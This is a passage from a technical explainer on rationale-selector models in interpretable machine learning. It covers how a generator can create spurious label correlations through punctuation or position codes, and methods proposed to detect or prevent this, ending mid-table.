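# Spurious correlations created by a rationale selector in clean data, and how to detect them

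## What is a rationale selector?

A rationale selector is a neural network that picks out a small part of an input, such as a phrase in a product review, and passes only that part to a second network, which classifies it. The selected part is called the rationale, and it also serves as the explanation. Someone who wants to know why the system rated a review as favourable can read the few words the rating is based on. Papers on text usually call the first network the generator, though some call it the selector or extractor. The second network is the predictor. The design comes from text, but researchers have also used it for images, where the generator selects patches, and for graphs, where it selects nodes.

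Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the rationale selector in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later papers call their model RNP, after the title. They were concerned that accurate neural networks gave people little means of checking the basis of a decision, in medicine for example. The more common remedy is to explain a finished model from outside. LIME, for instance, varies an input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the result. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, repeat the standing objection that the features such tools flag may not be the ones the model relied on. RNP avoids this objection by making the explanation a stage that the data must pass through.

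### One review, from input to output

Lei and colleagues use a review of an amber ale as an example. The reviewer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell, and the text discusses its colour, carbonation and aroma, and whether it is true to its style. The task is to predict the rating for look from the text alone.

The review is a sequence X = [x₁, …, xₗ], where l is the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) and each xᵢ is a list of numbers representing one token. The generator reads all l tokens and computes the probability of keeping each one. It then randomly samples the mask M, a row of l zeros and ones, from those probabilities. In the original model, the generator reads the text both forwards and backwards, so the probability for the word "color" depends on every other word in the review, including words the mask then removes.

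The rationale is the element-by-element product of mask and text:

Z = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, mₗxₗ]

A token with a 1 passes through unchanged. In the usual implementation, a token with a 0 becomes a blank, a list of zeros that keeps the token's place in the row. If the generator is well trained, the ones fall on "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor computes its answer from those six words with blanks on either side. Lei and colleagues, who called the predictor the "encoder", had it output a rating between 0 and 1. Most later work reduces the ratings to two classes, positive and negative, and has the predictor output a probability for each.

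The training data contain only reviews and their labels, and don't mark which words the generator should select. The generator learns from how well the predictor does with the selected words. It must choose among 2ˡ possible masks for a text of l tokens, which is more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of average length (about 145 tokens).

### What training rewards

Both networks work towards the same goal, which is to make the predictor's error small. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, averaged over the training set. With f_g for the generator, f_p for the predictor, and θ_g and θ_p for their adjustable parameters, the joint objective is

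minimise over θ_g and θ_p: H_c(Y, f_p(Z) | Z), where Z = M ⊙ X and M = f_g(X)

Behind this formula stands an idea from information theory. The mutual information I(Y;Z) between a label and a rationale is, as Chen, Song and colleagues put it in *Learning to Explain* (2018), a measure of how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It splits into two terms:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the text, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. Suppose half the reviews are positive and half are negative, so that H(Y) is one bit. A phrase that determines the label leaves no uncertainty, so it provides one bit of information. A phrase that makes one class 90 per cent likely leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it provides about 0.53 bits. A phrase equally common in positive and negative reviews provides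 no information about the label.

The data fix H(Y), so the generator can raise the mutual information only by lowering H(Y|Z). Nobody can compute that quantity directly for long texts, and cross-entropy stands in for it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, write out the link:

H_c(Y, Ŷ|Z) = H(Y|Z) + D_KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P(Ŷ|Z))

Here Ŷ is the predictor's output, and the last term measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, and it is zero when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right, so the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach is H(Y|Z). Until the predictor reaches that minimum, its error overstates the uncertainty, and the generator is working from a flawed estimate. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues) notes that the two objectives agree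 at the global optimum if both networks are flexible enough. Training may not reach that optimum. Even so, the criterion underlies nearly every method in the field, according to *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an alternative.

Left to this objective alone, the generator could simply keep the entire review. Two penalties prevent that. The form now in common use is

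Ω(M) = λ₁ · | ‖M‖₁/l − s | + λ₂ · Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The first term penalizes keeping a larger or smaller share of tokens than a target s, often 10 or 20 per cent. (The 2016 version penalized each word kept, with no target.) The second term counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1. Twelve consecutive words in the middle of a review require two switches, while twelve scattered words require twenty-four, so this penalty pushes the generator towards phrases that a person can read. Neither penalty depends on what the words mean. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts relative to accuracy.

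Networks learn by following gradients, but a hard choice between 0 and 1 has none. Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient by sampling several masks and comparing their losses. Bao, Chang and colleagues were early users of Gumbel-softmax, now the standard method, in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018). Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores for keeping and dropping each token, then converts them into soft values between 0 and 1, which approach a hard choice as a "temperature" setting falls (Jang, Gu and Poole, *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, 2016). In the variant that Dai and Goebel use, the predictor receives the rounded mask, but the gradient is computed as if rounding had changed nothing, so the error signal can flow back to the generator.

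### The beer and hotel reviews

Most of the evidence on text comes from two collections of online reviews. BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste, and an overall score. HotelReview holds hotel reviews, also rated by aspect, and researchers use the ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Each aspect is a separate task. Bao and colleagues set the usual cut-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a beer rating of 0.4 or less is negative and 0.6 or more is positive. For hotels, the dividing line is three stars.

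In the raw beer data, people who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, and Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5 per cent between the ratings. A model trained to judge appearance could therefore do well by finding praise of the taste. This is a dataset correlation, a misleading link that exists in the data before a generator selects any text. To weaken it, Lei and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicted each rating from the other four, then kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as those of a beer that looked good but tasted poor. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect.

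Liu, Niu and colleagues use this cleaned version to study correlations that do not come from the data. However, the filter used only ratings and did not check whether stray words or punctuation habits correlate with high ratings. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) deliberately uses the raw version as a harder test.

Researchers use human judgements of the right words only at the end, to compare with the generator's choices in the test set. For beer, annotators labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect it discusses. For hotels, Bao and colleagues had annotators mark rationales in 200 reviews per aspect.

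Sparsity is the average percentage of tokens that the generator keeps. Precision is the share of kept tokens that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the generator kept. Rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If annotators marked 20 tokens, the generator kept 25, and 15 tokens are in both sets, then precision is 60 per cent, recall is 75 per cent and F1 is about 67 per cent.

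An F1 score means little unless the sparsity is reported with it. People marked 18.5 per cent of the tokens for beer appearance, so a generator limited to selecting 10 per cent cannot recall much more than half of them. Liu, Niu and colleagues report that plain RNP scores an F1 of 48.8 on that task when it keeps about 10 per cent of the text, 72.1 at 20 per cent and 65.7 at 30 per cent.

The table shows their description of the annotated reviews alongside scores for plain RNP from *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). *FR* tuned the sparsity to roughly match that of the human annotations.

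| Task | Annotated reviews, positive / negative | Tokens people marked (%) | RNP accuracy (%) | RNP rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 923 / 13 | 18.5 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| Beer aroma | 848 / 29 | 15.6 | 85.2 | 58.1 |
| Beer palate | 785 / 20 | 12.4 | 90.0 | 65.5 |
| Hotel location | 104 / 96 | 8.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel service | 101 / 99 | 11.5 | 97.5 | 33.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99 / 101 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 31.6 |

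The annotated beer reviews are almost all favourable, so the beer scores show very little about how a generator behaves on unfavourable reviews. In the hotel rows, the predictor is 97.5 per cent accurate on service, even though people marked only about a third of the words it uses. The generator may have found real evidence that the annotators didn't mark, since Bao and colleagues point out that rationales are subjective and vary between annotators. Or the two networks may have come to rely on meaningless tokens, a failure known as degeneration. F1 can't distinguish these cases because it only measures agreement with people.

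### The guarantee and its gap

People trust such models because a token outside the rationale is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction, a property that Yu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion". They contrast this with attention, which gives every token a weight and can let a low-weight token affect the prediction substantially. In RNP, the blanked tokens are absent from the predictor's input. Recent papers describe the benefit similarly. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, states that the arrangement ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

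Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, observe that the literature accepts a rationale as faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its decision, if the selected text was provably the predictor's only input. They also list possible uses for a rationale. A person contesting a decision in a legal setting could point to words that the model wrongly ignored. A developer could tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong passage or from making the wrong prediction based on the right one.

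However, the guarantee covers only the predictor, which is half of the system. The full output is f_p(f_g(X) ⊙ X), where X appears twice. The generator f_g receives the whole review and produces the mask, and the predictor f_p receives only the words that the mask keeps. A word like "watery" may therefore never reach the predictor but still affect which other words do. The guarantee holds when the mask is fixed, because changing an excluded word then has no effect on the output. But when the full system runs, changing that word may change the mask.

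Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case of this, in which the generator itself could in effect classify the review and signal the answer by position, keeping words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. The predictor would then need only the pattern of blanks to identify the class. The rationale would still count as faithful by the accepted definition, because the selected text was the predictor's only input.

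*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives a non-text example. Suppose that an ice-cream stall makes sales when the temperature is 25°C or more and none when it is colder, so that temperature alone decides the outcome. A generator trained to select as little as possible can blank out the temperature on every warm day. The predictor learns that a blank means warm and remains just as accurate, but the explanation for those days leaves out the only feature that mattered. In a beer review, the generator could signal the class just by keeping a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

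## How can selection create a correlation that the data lack?

Nearly every beer review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the beer. It becomes informative only if the generator selects it for one class and not the other. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that training can produce such a generator unintentionally, even on a clean dataset, where irrelevant features don't correlate with the label. In their example, the task was to judge the appearance of a murky, honey-coloured beer from a favourable review. Plain RNP selected a full stop as the rationale, and the predictor still gave the right answer. They call the example cherry-picked, and one review can't show how often this happens.

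To state the problem exactly, they treat a review X as a collection of parts, {T₁, …, Tₙ, R}. R is the real rationale, such as the passage about the beer's colour. Each T is a trivial pattern, a part that is statistically independent of the label:

P(Y | T) = P(Y)

In this simplified model, the generator passes on one part, Z, of each review. Earlier methods treated the resulting pairs (Z, Y) as a representative sample of how text and labels are correlated in the data. Liu, Niu and colleagues object that the generator chose which text went into the sample.

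The definition is slightly too broad because it tests each part on its own. The word "not" could be equally common in both classes and still reverse the meaning of "good", so a part can be independent of the label without being irrelevant to it. Full stops are a safer example of an irrelevant part.

### A worked example with 2,000 reviews

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop and a comma. The generator keeps a full stop from 900 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones. It keeps a comma from the rest.

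| | Generator keeps "." | Generator keeps "," | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negative reviews | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Someone who learns that a review contains a full stop has learned nothing, since they all do. Someone who learns that the generator selected the full stop can be fairly confident about the label:

P(positive | "." is present) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

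P(positive | "." is selected) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.9

The mutual information rises from zero to about half a bit:

I(Y;Z) = 1 − (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The accuracy term in the training objective gives this symbol the same value as a real phrase that is equally predictive.

A less lopsided split can also create a correlation. Liu, Niu and colleagues state the condition as an inequality, which holds when a pattern t₊ occurs with the positive class more often than chance after the generator samples.

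P(Y=1 | Z=t₊, g) > P(Y=1)

If the generator kept full stops from 600 positive and 400 negative reviews, a kept full stop would carry only 0.03 bits of information about the label. At 800 and 200 it would carry 0.28 bits, and at 1,000 and 0 it would carry one full bit.

The mask depends only on the review and some random noise during sampling, so by the data-processing inequality, the rationale can't carry more information about the label than the whole review does. To split the reviews 900 to 100, the generator must have used something that differs between the classes, most likely words such as "pleasant" and "watery" that the predictor never receives.

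### What exactly is being conditioned on?

Liu, Niu and colleagues explain this with conditional probability. The predictor trains on pairs drawn from P(Y, Z | g), where g is the generator, but earlier work treated them as if they came from P(Y, Z). Two variables can be independent overall but dependent once a third is known.

Their causal graph is meant to show why that happens here. Suppose the generator has selected the trivial pattern T₁. The next training step changes its parameters by an amount that depends on the old parameters, the selected pattern and the label:

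θ′_g = h(θ_g, T₁, Y)

Here h stands for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the update. In the graph, arrows from T₁ and Y both point to the updated generator. Statisticians call such a variable a collider, and knowing its value can make its causes dependent. For example, if a bell rings whenever two independent fair coin tosses match, anyone who hears it can look at one coin and know the other. The argument is that T₁ and Y can likewise become dependent given the generator.

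The general principle is correct, but the phrase "given the generator" is easy to misread. After training, the parameters are fixed numbers, and conditioning on them doesn't change the reviews. All 2,000 still contain a full stop, and half are still positive, so for a newly drawn review P(Y | T, θ_g) equals P(Y | T), which is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 only when we also condition on this generator having selected the full stop from this review. Whether the review contains a full stop and whether the generator kept it are different variables, and the second depends on everything else in the review. The published graph describes a training update. It explains how the parameters come to depend on the training reviews, but not why a finished generator's choices are correlated with the label in reviews that weren't used in training.

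A collider does appear if the selection replaces the generator in the graph. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 reviews in each class contain a dash, so that dashes and labels are independent in the whole dataset. The generator keeps the dash from 450 of the 500 positive reviews and 50 of the 500 negative ones. Among the 1,500 reviews from which it did not keep a dash, 10 per cent of those that contain one are positive (50 of 500), compared with 50 per cent of those without one (500 of 1,000). Once the outcome of the selection is known, the mere presence of a dash is therefore informative about the label. The arrows from the dash and the sentiment both point to the selection, because a dash has to be present before the generator can keep it, and the sentiment of the review affects whether it does.

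With full stops the picture is simpler, since a symbol found in every review can't vary with anything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, had already drawn the graph for this case. Their example is a negative review of a beer's smell, from which the generator keeps a dash:

dash selected ← text about the smell → label

The text about the smell determines the label. It also affects the mask, because the generator reads it. The selection and the label therefore have a common cause, and the correlation between them disappears if that text is held fixed. An earlier paper, which shares several authors with the work of Liu, Niu and colleagues, called this "mask correlation" and identified it with degeneration. It is a clear precedent for the selector-added correlation that Liu, Niu and colleagues present as a new type. Their later work focuses explicitly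 on clean datasets and adds an attacker, a second generator that searches for the patterns a predictor has wrongly learned.

### Correlations already in the data

*D-Separation* contrasts mask correlation with "feature correlation", which is a dataset correlation in the terms used here. A reputable brewery tends to make beer that both tastes and smells good, so praise for the taste goes with a high rating for smell. The paper gives this some made-up numbers. Half of the beers come from a reputable brand. Those beers have a 90 per cent chance of a good taste and, separately, a 90 per cent chance of a good smell, while for the other beers both chances are 10 per cent. The smell label agrees with the text about the smell 90 per cent of the time. It follows that

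P(good smell | good taste) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(positive smell label | good taste) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Praise for the taste thus carries about 0.20 bits of information about the smell label.

A search of the raw text can find this link because it is in the reviews themselves. *UNMASK* (2026), a tool for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has a language model propose surface patterns that recur in the training texts, each with an expression that is true or false of any given text. But the expression "contains a full stop" would be true of all 2,000 reviews, so it couldn't correlate with the label, and the search would miss the correlation added by the selector.

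A dataset correlation can also involve punctuation. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) inserted commas and full stops into film reviews and made the choice of symbol depend on the label. The setting that controlled this dependence was 0.9 in one part of the training data and 0.7 in the other, but 0.1 and 0.3 in the test data, which reversed the correlation. RNP selected the inserted punctuation in 78.24 per cent of test reviews, and its accuracy was 72.25 per cent. Their own method never selected the inserted punctuation, and its accuracy was 87.05 per cent.

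The resulting rationales would look much like the lone full stop from the beer review, but here the punctuation predicted the label before the generator selected anything, and accuracy suffered when the data changed. When the generator adds the correlation itself, it selects text in the same way on new reviews of the same sort, and the predictor still predicts the right label from that text, so test accuracy can stay high. Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore don't regard accuracy as a good measure of whether a method works.

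### Looking for what stays stable

The method that avoided the punctuation is INVRAT, short for invariant rationalization. Chang and colleagues introduce it with a beer review labeled positive for smell. One sentence describes the smell, another the palate, and a third sums up the beer. All three predict the smell label, but only the first adequately explains it.

They construct a case in which each of the three sentences predicts the label with 90 per cent reliability. The smell sentence determines the label, the overall verdict depends on the label, and the palate sentence depends on the other two sentences. Maximizing mutual information therefore doesn't lead the generator to select the smell sentence, which is the right one, over the others.

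Their solution is to divide the data into environments, groups of examples in which the mix of features differs. Suppose that good smells make up 50 per cent of the first environment and 60 per cent of the second. The smell sentence is exactly as reliable as before. The others are not:

| Sentence | Positive label, given a positive sentence | Negative label, given a negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
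| Any of the three, first environment | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Smell, second environment | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall verdict, second environment | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Palate, second environment | 0.912 | 0.883 |

INVRAT uses two predictors to detect such shifts. Both receive the rationale, and one also receives the environment E. If the extra information helps, the rationale's meaning must differ between environments, and the generator pays a penalty. The aim is to satisfy

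H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Chang and colleagues suggest the brand of beer as a possible environment, but for their experiment they grouped the raw beer reviews by how closely the rating for the target aspect followed the ratings for the others. With rationales of 20 words, INVRAT raised rationale F1 from RNP's 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance and from 34.3 to 42.6 for aroma. In work by other researchers, *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies INVRAT to toxic language, and *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea to graphs, looking for parts of a graph whose relation to the label holds across different distributions.

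A punctuation code can meet the same condition. Suppose the 2,000 reviews are split into two environments of 1,000, each half positive, and the same generator is equally reliable in both. In each environment, it keeps a full stop from 450 of the 500 positive reviews and 50 of the 500 negative ones, so a review with a selected full stop is positive with probability 0.9. Knowing the environment doesn't help the second predictor, so the penalty is zero. Chang and colleagues balanced the labels in their beer environments in the same way.

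The penalty would have some effect if the classes were unequal. If 60 per cent of the reviews in one environment were positive, a review there with a selected full stop would be positive with probability 0.931. But the generator could remove that discrepancy by selecting a full stop from every positive review and from no negative one. The selection would then determine the class with or without E, and the constraint would hold exactly. INVRAT might still help indirectly on raw data. If the generator inferred the class from comments about the palate, the reliability of its code would vary between environments, and the penalty would push it towards using comments about the smell instead, though the predictor could still receive only punctuation.

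In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimization, the general technique that INVRAT adapts, on ordinary text classifiers with no generator. One of the three kinds of shortcut they created was selection bias, where both the label and some other feature influence whether an example gets into the dataset. Such selection changes how often the two occur together without changing the value of either, so it closely resembles the generator's sampling. The technique beat standard training in all nine of their set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, when the shortcut reversed at test time. However, it relies on the shortcut's agreement with the label differing between environments, and they had deliberately set that agreement to 70 per cent of examples in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. A generator applied alike to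 every environment need not produce such a difference. Their selection also removes whole texts once, before training begins, whereas a rationale generator removes parts of every review and changes its choices as its parameters change.

### Adjusting for a common cause

Another approach tries to remove the influence of whatever makes the misleading feature and the label occur together. *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from criminal law. Words about violence and death often accompany a charge of intentional homicide, which is more common than manslaughter. A model may therefore predict intentional homicide whenever it finds such words and ignore words that indicate negligence.

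Their method, Inter-RAT, assumes a confounder C, a background factor that influences the text, the rationale and the label. It uses backdoor adjustment, which works out a relationship separately for each value of the confounder and then averages the results according to how common each value is:

P(Z | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Z | X, c) P(c)

do(X) means setting the text by intervention, which removes its dependence on the confounder C. In the 2,000 reviews, the natural confounder would be the brand. But within each brand, the generator could still keep the full stop in nine in ten positive reviews and one in ten negative ones. Selection is linked to the label through the text about the beer, so averaging over brands doesn't remove the link.

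Yue and colleagues come close to identifying the generator's own contribution to the spurious correlation. They reason that there should be no misleading link between rationale and label, because the prediction is based only on the rationale. They find one anyway, and attribute it to the sparsity constraint, the penalty that keeps rationales short. Their remedy is again a causal intervention based on the confounder.

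Both approaches have difficulties even with the correlations they were designed for. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out that confounders are usually unobservable, and that dividing data into useful environments requires knowing much about the misleading features beforehand. They treat clean data as the easy case, in which training guides the generator from noise towards the true causes of the label. But the 2,000-review example shows that clean data alone can't guarantee this, because noise becomes informative once the generator's choice of it depends on the class.

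Some causal criteria look better suited to the problem, but estimating them can reintroduce it. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) scores a rationale by the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient for the label. In principle, a full stop should score low, because replacing it wouldn't change the reviewer's opinion of the beer. But if the score is estimated with a predictor that has learned the punctuation code, replacing the full stop changes the prediction, so the full stop appears necessary.

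*D-Separation* proposes a criterion meant for both kinds of correlation, which is that the rest of the text should provide no further information about the label once the rationale is given, or P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). It proves that a rationale meeting this condition must include all the direct causes of the label, but the proof treats the rationale as a fixed set of variables. When the selection varies from review to review, a perfect punctuation code also meets the condition, because a selected full stop already determines the label and the unselected words add no information. This is a gap in the theoretical guarantee and doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

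### When both kinds occur together

In the raw beer reviews, a generator can exploit both feature correlation and mask correlation. *D-Separation* illustrates each with a review whose smell label RNP predicts correctly: a positive review where RNP uses comments on taste in place of comments on smell, and a negative one where a dash signals the label.

A selection can also strengthen a correlation that the data already have. In the made-up brand figures, 756 of every 1,000 reviews that praise a beer's taste have a positive smell label. If the generator selects the praise in 90 per cent of those 756 reviews but in only 30 per cent of the other 244, the praise appears in the selections from about 680 positive and 73 negative reviews. Selected praise for the taste then goes with a positive smell label about 90 per cent of the time, up from 75.6 per cent in the full data, and the generator's choices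 cause that increase. To separate the two effects, one has to count how often the pattern goes with each label in the full texts and then in the selections. The cleaned beer reviews need this check as well, because the filter that produced them used only ratings.

A remedy for correlations that the selector creates can increase its reliance on correlations already in the data. An earlier design called 3PLAYER tries to prevent degeneration by adding a predictor that works from the unselected words and penalizing the generator when that predictor succeeds. Chang and colleagues left 3PLAYER out of their film-review comparison because it was bound to fail. The added predictor could have inferred the label from any inserted comma or full stop left unselected, so the generator would have had to put all of them in the rationale.

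## Why can joint training favour meaningless selections?

The punctuation code in the 2,000 reviews is useless unless the predictor learns to decode it. Such a code can still score better on the training objective than a meaningful rationale, because the objective measures only the prediction error and the amount and layout of the text kept, and a code can do well on all of these. Whether training produces such a code depends on where the two networks start and how each adapts to the other.

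### The cheapest selection is a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, worked out what the best possible solution looks like when a generator and a predictor train together. Their objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

E[ log f_p(Y | Z) − λR(M) ]

The first term is the negative cross-entropy, and R is a penalty that rises with the number of features kept. For text, a feature is a token.

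Their Lemma 1 assumes that the label is a deterministic function of the input, so the full review always determines the class, and that there are no more classes than features. Under these conditions, a jointly trained model at its optimum selects at most one feature from any input.

The proof works by counting masks. Each dropped feature becomes a special value that no real feature can take, so the predictor can always detect which features the generator kept. The mask can therefore encode the class. With D features, one mask keeps nothing and D masks keep exactly one feature, so D + 1 masks keep at most one feature, which is enough to give each of up to D classes its own mask.

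Suppose that reviews of 145 tokens fall into three classes. This code would do:

| Class | Share of reviews | Generator keeps | Predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | nothing | only blanks |
| Mixed | 30% | the first token | a word in first place |
| Negative | 20% | the second token | a word in second place |

The predictor only has to check which position is filled, whatever the word there. The error is zero, and the generator keeps an average of half a token per review. A model that kept six words from every review, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", could at best match that error, and it would be penalised for twelve times as many tokens. Giving the blank mask to the most common class minimises the penalty.

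No optimum keeps more than one token from a review, because any model that does can be improved. If each class is assigned its own token position, the selector can keep only the token at the correct class's position in every review from which it previously kept anything. The predictor can then identify the class of each of those reviews with certainty from the token's position, and the penalty is lower because the selector keeps fewer tokens.

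Under the lemma, the one selected feature can still be meaningful, since a single word sometimes settles the class. But if the evidence in a review is two words, such as "not" and "good", an optimal model can't select both. L2X, the jointly trained model from *Learning to Explain*, came close to the extreme case in practice, classifying handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from one selected pixel.

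The lemma does not cover the usual penalty for text, because that penalty sets a target for the share of tokens kept. With a target of 10 per cent, a generator is penalised for keeping only one token out of 145. It can still use many codes, since there are about 10¹⁹ ways to keep 14 tokens out of 145. The continuity penalty is high for most of these selections, but it is lowest for a run of 14 tokens at the very beginning or the very end of a review, and those two selections are enough to encode two classes. Each requires only one switch between 0 and 1, while a run in the middle requires two. A generator that keeps the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones therefore receives a smaller penalty than one that picks out a phrase in the middle.

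The text of a real review doesn't always determine its class. Lemma 3 in the same paper covers uncertain labels by letting each mask stand for a set of class probabilities. A text of 145 tokens has 146 masks that keep at most one token, more than enough to express the probability of a positive label to the nearest percentage point. Allowing two tokens raises the number of masks to 10,586. Lemma 3 is weaker than Lemma 1 because it shows only that suitable codes exist, not that every optimum is such a code.

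### Features that decide which others matter

A rationale can also contain real evidence but leave out something essential. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, imaging of the heart is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which other test matters.

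A jointly trained generator can use the troponin value to choose whether to give the predictor the heart imaging or the X-ray. The predictor then applies a different rule to each test, without needing the troponin value. A doctor reading the rationale would not learn that troponin had played any part.

Lemma 2 generalises this. It assumes that the true relation between input and label is a tree that branches on control flow features and ends in leaves that each use a different set of features. One model keeps the features in the relevant leaf and the control flow features on the path to it, while another keeps only the features in the leaf. Both predict as well as possible, but the second has a smaller penalty, so it scores better on the objective. The proof compares only these two models. When the label is certain, Lemma 1 may give a model with an even smaller penalty.

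To test the prediction, Jethani and colleagues generated data with eleven random features. The sign of the eleventh determined which group of the other features set the label's probability, so a complete explanation would always include it. Three jointly trained methods, each run on three such datasets, selected it between 24.3 and 61.5 per cent of the time. The lemma implies the figure should be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete optimization in one method and, in L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was loose enough to include the eleventh without penalty. In these tests, a model closer to its optimum would have given worse explanations.

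### Nodes that every graph contains

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of linked nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. It defines an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. Like the full stop and comma found in every beer review, these nodes can't indicate the class by their presence.

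Write φ(G) for the correct class of a graph G, and z_y for the anchor node assigned to class y. Theorem 1 concerns this pair of networks:

generator: e(G) = z_φ(G)

predictor: g(z_y) = y

The generator selects the node assigned to the correct class, and the predictor maps that node back to the class. By the theorem, such a pair achieves optimal true risk, meaning that no other solution has a lower expected loss, penalties included, over the whole data distribution. The theorem holds for the loss functions of five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. It assumes that φ is deterministic, that the generator selects each node fully or not at all, and that every explanation contains at least one node.

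Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes linked at random. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, unconnected to the rest. The generator selects the violet node when there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The predictor then predicts class 1 for violet and class 0 for green.

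Consider a graph with six red nodes, four blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The generator selects the green node, and the predictor correctly gives class 0. SMGNN's loss penalises the share of nodes selected, which here is one in twelve. Selecting all the red and blue nodes, whose counts decide the class, would make the penalty ten times as large without improving the prediction. A reader would conclude from the explanation that the green node mattered, although every graph of the other class also contains it.

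The choice of colour for each class is also arbitrary. A second model could use violet for class 0 and green for class 1 and be just as good, so two optimal models could give different explanations for the same graph.

In Theorem 2, the anchors don't have to be single nodes present in every graph. They can be larger uninformative subgraphs that differ from graph to graph. As long as these are no larger than the real explanation, and each class has its own set, a model that selects them can have a risk no higher than one that selects the real explanation.

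Both theorems prove that such solutions exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this, and the results from their ordinarily trained models support it. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, GSAT selected the digit, while some of SMGNN's explanations consisted of background pixels. A perturbation test rejected 2.4 per cent of GSAT's explanations and 99.5 per cent of SMGNN's, although Theorem 1 covers both designs. SMGNN also highlighted green and violet nodes in the coloured graphs, but it consistently chose emotional words in sentences from film reviews. Theorem 1 therefore can't predict what a particular model will do on a particular dataset.

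They also trained models to use a code by adding a loss term that rewarded a chosen uninformative selection for each class. On the digits, accuracy rose from 89.9 to 95.3 per cent for SMGNN and from 41.8 to 94.7 per cent for DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the graph and falls outside the theorem. GSAT's accuracy fell by about one point. They suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can help a model train. However, the added term also gives the generator the class of each training graph directly, which may account for some of the gain.

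### Degeneration

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had described the same kind of failure in text in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the paper that introduced 3PLAYER. They define degeneration as a rationale encoding the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of containing words that explain it. In their toy example, the generator keeps only the first word of a text in class 0 and only the last word of a text in class 1.

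They set out three conditions for a good rationale. It should be sufficient, meaning that it predicts the label as well as the full text does. It should be compact, with few words in few pieces. And it should be comprehensive, which they define through the unselected text Zᶜ:

H(Y | Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h

Comprehensiveness requires the leftover words to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a margin h. The first-word code is sufficient and compact, but it isn't comprehensive, because nearly everything the reviewer wrote about the beer is still in the leftover text. The standard objective doesn't include this third condition.

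Degeneration requires a generator that can infer the label accurately. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tests a generator that is given a predicted label as an additional input. A separate classifier makes this prediction from the full text. The change was meant to improve accuracy, but the paper warns that it would make degeneration worse.

| Task and measure (%) | Ordinary RNP | Generator also given the predicted label |
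|---|---|---|
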